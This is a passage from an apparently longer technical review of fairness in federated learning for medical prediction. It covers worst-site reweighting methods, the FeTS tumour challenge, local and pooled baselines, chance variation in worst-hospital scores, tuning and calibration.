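| AAggFF-S (the paper's method) | 89.8 | 85.2 ± 3.9 | 56.6 | 41.8 ± 4.4 |

AFL did not improve the worst client's score on either task. The q-fair result on skin lesions looks like failed training, since the average score halved as well.

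AAggFF-S also gives more weight to clients with higher losses. Its server uses the losses from all earlier rounds, so one bad round moves the weights less. It divides each loss by the round's average and compresses the result into a fixed range. A client whose loss is ten times the average then gets little more weight than one whose loss is three times the average, which limits the damage from a client with noisy or mislabelled data.

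Its 15-point gain for the worst-performing skin client is the best evidence so far that reweighting can help a badly served medical site. I would still want another team to repeat it on a stricter measure than top-five accuracy. The comparison didn't include clients that trained alone or a pooled model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a dermatology clinic could have had in either of those ways. On the clinical text, where guessing would have scored 50, no method raised the worst client's score by more than a point.

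*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a competition run by the FeTS brain-tumour project, in which seven teams tried to find the best way to combine updates from 23 simulated sites. One team used multiple gradient descent, which looks for an update that lowers every site's loss at once. The team came last and reported that the method did worse than FedAvg. The leading teams combined several weights for each site, and most of them also trained on only some sites in each round.

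### Good averages and failing sites

In the second part of the same competition, the organisers sent 41 tumour-outlining models, all trained on pooled scans, to 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at most institutions, and the winner's median Dice score was usually above 0.9, compared with about 0.83 between two experts outlining the same tumour. But these good averages hid failures. All the models did worse at a few institutions, and even the winner failed badly on individual patients.

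The leading models scored similarly within each institution, but their scores varied far more between institutions. If 41 teams with different networks and losses all do poorly at the same hospitals, the cause is probably in those hospitals' scans or labels. Models failed both at institutions that had supplied training scans and at institutions that hadn't. In some recognisable failures, they mistook bright areas caused by another disease for swelling around the tumour, or missed small spots of tumour separate from the main one.

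Label errors were part of the problem. An organiser reviewed 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions and found major errors in the expert outlines of 125, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or very noisy, and 43 marked blood as active tumour. The organisers dropped the 125 cases from the final analysis, which barely changed the results.

The errors in the expert outlines matter more for training than for the ranking. When the organisers sorted the cases by how well a leading model agreed with the expert outline, the lowest fifth contained 54.4% of the faulty cases. In that fifth, 28% of cases were faulty, compared with 6% of the rest. Giving extra weight to the cases with the highest losses would therefore give extra weight to wrong outlines. None of the 41 models used worst-group training, so the competition shows the problem but did not test this remedy.

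### A hospital's own model as the baseline

Averages also don't show whether a hospital benefits from joining. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used national registry data to predict which patients would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They trained one model across Denmark and Norway and one in each country alone, then tested all three in both countries. The table gives ROC-AUC with 95% intervals.

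| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) |
| Denmark's own | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) |
| Norway's own | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) |

In Norway, the country's own model scored 0.802 and the federated model 0.791. The intervals overlap almost completely, so these scores are not evidence that joining harmed Norway, still less that it helped. Without the last row, this problem would not be visible, because the federated model does as well as any other remaining model in both countries. The federated model also closely resembles the Danish model, perhaps because Denmark supplied more of the records.

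Wiqvist and colleagues presented these results in a poster headed with the claim that federated learning improves generalisability. They measured this by the difference between a model's scores in the two countries, which was 0.014 for the federated model, 0.015 for Denmark's and 0.018 for Norway's. These differences are far too close to distinguish with intervals this wide. A model could also reduce the difference by performing worse in Denmark.

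Federated training should give each hospital a model at least as good as the one it could train alone. If worst-group training raised the weakest hospital's score from 0.70 to 0.74, but that hospital could reach 0.78 alone, its patients would be better off with its own model.

The iron-deficiency project at Amsterdam's university hospital and the English blood service trained a separate model on each site's data. The sites differ in their rates of deficiency and in whom they test. The hospital tests ferritin when a doctor has a reason to, which favours severe cases, and its patients' median age is about 60. The blood service tested every donor in a trial and excluded people already known to be anaemic, so its cases are early, mild and harder to detect from a blood count. Among people who were not deficient, the median ferritin was 602 at the hospital and 39 among the donors.

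The table adds 95% intervals to the ROC-AUC scores and gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of people with the deficiency whom the model flags and the share of other people whom it does not flag.

| Training | ROC-AUC, hospital | ROC-AUC, donors | Balanced accuracy, hospital | Balanced accuracy, donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0.947 (0.939–0.955) | 0.856 (0.844–0.867) | 0.896 | 0.734 |
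| FedAvg | 0.938 (0.934–0.942) | 0.843 (0.835–0.852) | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| FedProx | 0.945 (0.940–0.949) | 0.849 (0.845–0.853) | 0.854 | 0.777 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 (0.959–0.960) | 0.867 (0.865–0.869) | 0.890 | 0.788 |

The donors are the worse-off site on both ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy. FedAvg lowered their ROC-AUC by 0.013 but raised their balanced accuracy by 0.038. ROC-AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, while balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off for calling someone deficient. Zhang and colleagues chose those cut-offs on separate validation records. They didn't check calibration, which they list as a limitation.

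FedMAP's intervals are suspiciously narrow. At the hospital, its interval is 0.0008 wide, compared with 0.015 for training alone on the same 100,096 test records. About 1,600 of those people were deficient, and the standard formula for the uncertainty of a ROC-AUC gives a width of about 0.013 here. FedMAP's intervals probably measure something else, such as the variation between training runs. For the donors, the same formula would give FedMAP an interval of about 0.856 to 0.878, which overlaps the interval for training alone. A paired test on the same people might still find a real difference, but the paper doesn't report one.

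Federated learning compares more favourably with local training when the sites are small. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, divided one hospital's records among artificial clients and predicted which patients would return within 30 days. In the more uneven of two splits, the lowest client score was 0.717 with local training, 0.757 with FedAvg and 0.822 with a personalised method in which each client kept part of the model to itself. In the more even split, the lowest score was 0.839 with FedAvg and 0.836 with the personalised method. The personalised method outperformed FedAvg only in the uneven split, where it gained 0.065 for the lowest client and 0.025 for the average client.

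### The worst of many small sites

Even if a model worked equally well at every hospital, the hospitals' measured scores would differ by chance. The lowest score therefore tends to understate the model's performance, unlike the average, especially when there are many hospitals with few test patients each.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% at every hospital. The table shows the average test accuracy of the lowest-scoring hospital, which would fall below 80% only because of which patients happened to be in the test sets.

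| Test patients per hospital | 4 hospitals | 10 hospitals | 50 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.9% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| 400 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| 2,500 | 79.2% | 78.8% | 78.2% |

With four hospitals and 100 test patients at each, chance alone would produce an average gap of about eight points between the best and worst hospitals, so a gap of that size would not be evidence of unfairness.

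*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) covers four hospitals with 98 to 242 patients each. Accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 82.5% when each hospital trained its own model, and from 83.2% to 86.3% with FedProx. The standard deviation between hospitals fell by 56%, from 3.21 points to 1.42, which the paper calls fairness. But if all four hospitals had the same true accuracy of 78%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, even if every patient were used for testing. The original differences may therefore have been mostly noise. The rise in all four scores is more convincing than the smaller spread between hospitals.

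ROC-AUC is even noisier when the outcome is rare, because its precision depends on the number of patients who had the outcome. The eICU database of American intensive-care records includes 49 hospitals with at least 100 deaths each. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) trained models on these hospitals and set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, which leaves about 408 stays and 41 deaths at an average hospital. If the true ROC-AUC were 0.82 everywhere, chance alone would still put the lowest of the 49 at about 0.73 on a single test set and the highest at about 0.91.

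*Distributed Prediction under Heterogeneity with Unidentifiable Parameter* (2026) is one of the few papers to report the worst hospital's error. It predicted how much longer coma patients in the same database would stay, at ten hospitals with a median of 192 patients each. Its method's error varied least between hospitals and was much lower at the worst hospital than that of the other methods. With so few patients per hospital, however, a few very long stays can determine which hospital is worst.

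Chance can also make the weakest sites seem to gain the most. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared FedMAP with local training at 25 blood-donation centres. Twenty-four did better with FedMAP, which is strong evidence of a general benefit. The paper also reports that centres with lower local scores gained more, with a correlation of −0.74 between local score and gain. Part of that correlation arises because the gain is the federated score minus the local score, so bad luck that lowers a centre's local score also increases its gain.

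Researchers can address this by identifying the worst hospital on one half of the test patients and measuring its accuracy on the other half. In the example with 80% accuracy everywhere, the hospital that came last on the first half would average 80% on the second. Researchers can also compare the observed spread between hospitals with the spread that chance would produce, as in the heart-disease example.

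Pfohl and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test set and found both methods' worst group scores on the same resampled patients. Resampling adds noise, which biases the worst score downwards, but most of the bias cancels when they subtract one method's score from the other's. The intervals for the difference are therefore more trustworthy than the worst-case scores.

### Settings, repeated runs and calibration

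Choices unrelated to fairness can change results more than the choice of training method does. Tertulino and colleagues compared seven federated methods, none of them a worst-group method, on a network of the 49 hospitals and a network of 12 care units in a single Boston hospital. The best and worst methods differed in ROC-AUC by 0.009 across the hospitals and by 0.019 across the care units.

In the care-unit network studied by Tertulino and colleagues, FedAvg performed best after about seven rounds on average and then declined. Its model from round 50 had an ROC-AUC 0.084 lower than its best model. This decline may explain the large differences between methods in some earlier studies. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), FedProx beat FedAvg by 0.040 and 0.053 on the two main measures after 50 rounds. When Tertulino and colleagues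 kept each method's best round, FedProx led by 0.003 across their care units. The benchmark also found that its best shared model performed unevenly across its five clients.

Tuning matters just as much. The best local learning rate for SCAFFOLD was a hundred times larger on the 49 hospitals than on the care units, and tuning it and the server's step size raised ROC-AUC on the hospitals by 0.023. Worst-group methods are at least as sensitive, so a comparison that reuses FedAvg's settings is weak evidence about them. Information unavailable at prediction time can also inflate results. Counts of a patient's diagnosis and procedure codes raised ROC-AUC by 0.038 in a separate test, but staff assign those codes at discharge, long after the prediction is due.

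Tertulino and colleagues repeated every main comparison ten times with different splits of the patients. They used a test of how consistently one method beats another across the runs. Its smallest possible p-value is 0.002 with ten runs, 0.06 with five and 0.25 with three, so three runs can't give a significant result, however large the gain. Repeated runs also reduce the noise from small test sets, because most patients are in the test set at least once over ten splits, but they can't make up for a hospital having few patients in total.

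With this protocol, federated training across the 49 hospitals performed as well as training on their pooled records. SCAFFOLD reached a ROC-AUC of 0.819, and the pooled model reached 0.818. The study didn't test hospitals training alone, so it doesn't show how many of the 49 gained by joining.

It checked calibration, which none of the nine earlier studies in its comparison had reported. Because deaths were rare, all seven methods gave extra weight to patients who died, and the models then badly overestimated risk. Even the least biased method made the odds of death about eight times too high, which turns a true risk of 10% into a predicted 47%. ROC-AUC didn't reveal this, because the models still ranked patients well. Fitting a curve from predicted to actual risk on validation patients removed almost all of the bias without changing the ranking.

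Worst-group training can distort risks in the same way. When it gives more weight to a hospital where many patients die, the shared model learns that hospital's death rate and overestimates risk everywhere else. In the two-clinic example, the model gave every patient a 50% risk, even at the clinic where all of them had the disease. A hospital could correct the predictions with its own records if they included enough outcomes to fit the curve.

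### What a fair test would include

Some studies here tested a worst-group method on separate sites, and others trained a model on each site's data alone, but none did both.

| Study | Sites | Each site alone | Pooled model | Worst-group method | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | None, only patient groups | Yes, by group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naseer and Butt | 4 simulated | No | Yes | No | Not applicable |
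| *Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making* | 6 and 11 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tertulino and colleagues | 49 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wiqvist and colleagues | 2 | Yes | No | No | No |

The column for training alone shows whether a hospital should join. The pooled-model column shows how much of a gap between hospitals comes from federated learning and how much from the patients. The calibration column shows whether doctors can take a predicted risk at face value. A worst-group method also needs to be compared with an equally carefully tuned FedAvg, with the score and interval reported for every site, so that readers can see whether the worst site differs from the rest by more than chance.

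The best way to estimate how a model will perform at a hospital that hasn't joined yet is to test it at a hospital left out of training. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* did this for anal cancer, which is so rare that no centre has many patients. The researchers trained models on 1,428 patients across 14 centres. They tested them by leaving out one centre at a time, and then on 277 patients at two centres not involved in training. The models ranked two patients' risk in the right order 68% to 79% of the time, and their calibration was consistent across these tests. The study used ordinary federated training, but a worst-group method could be tested the same way.

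Such a test would need more patients than many hospitals have. Suppose worst-group training raises the weakest hospital's accuracy by three points, and that for one patient in ten, only one of the two models is right. The hospital would need about 870 test patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Hospital C has 500 records for training and testing together, so it could not reliably tell on its own whether the method had helped.
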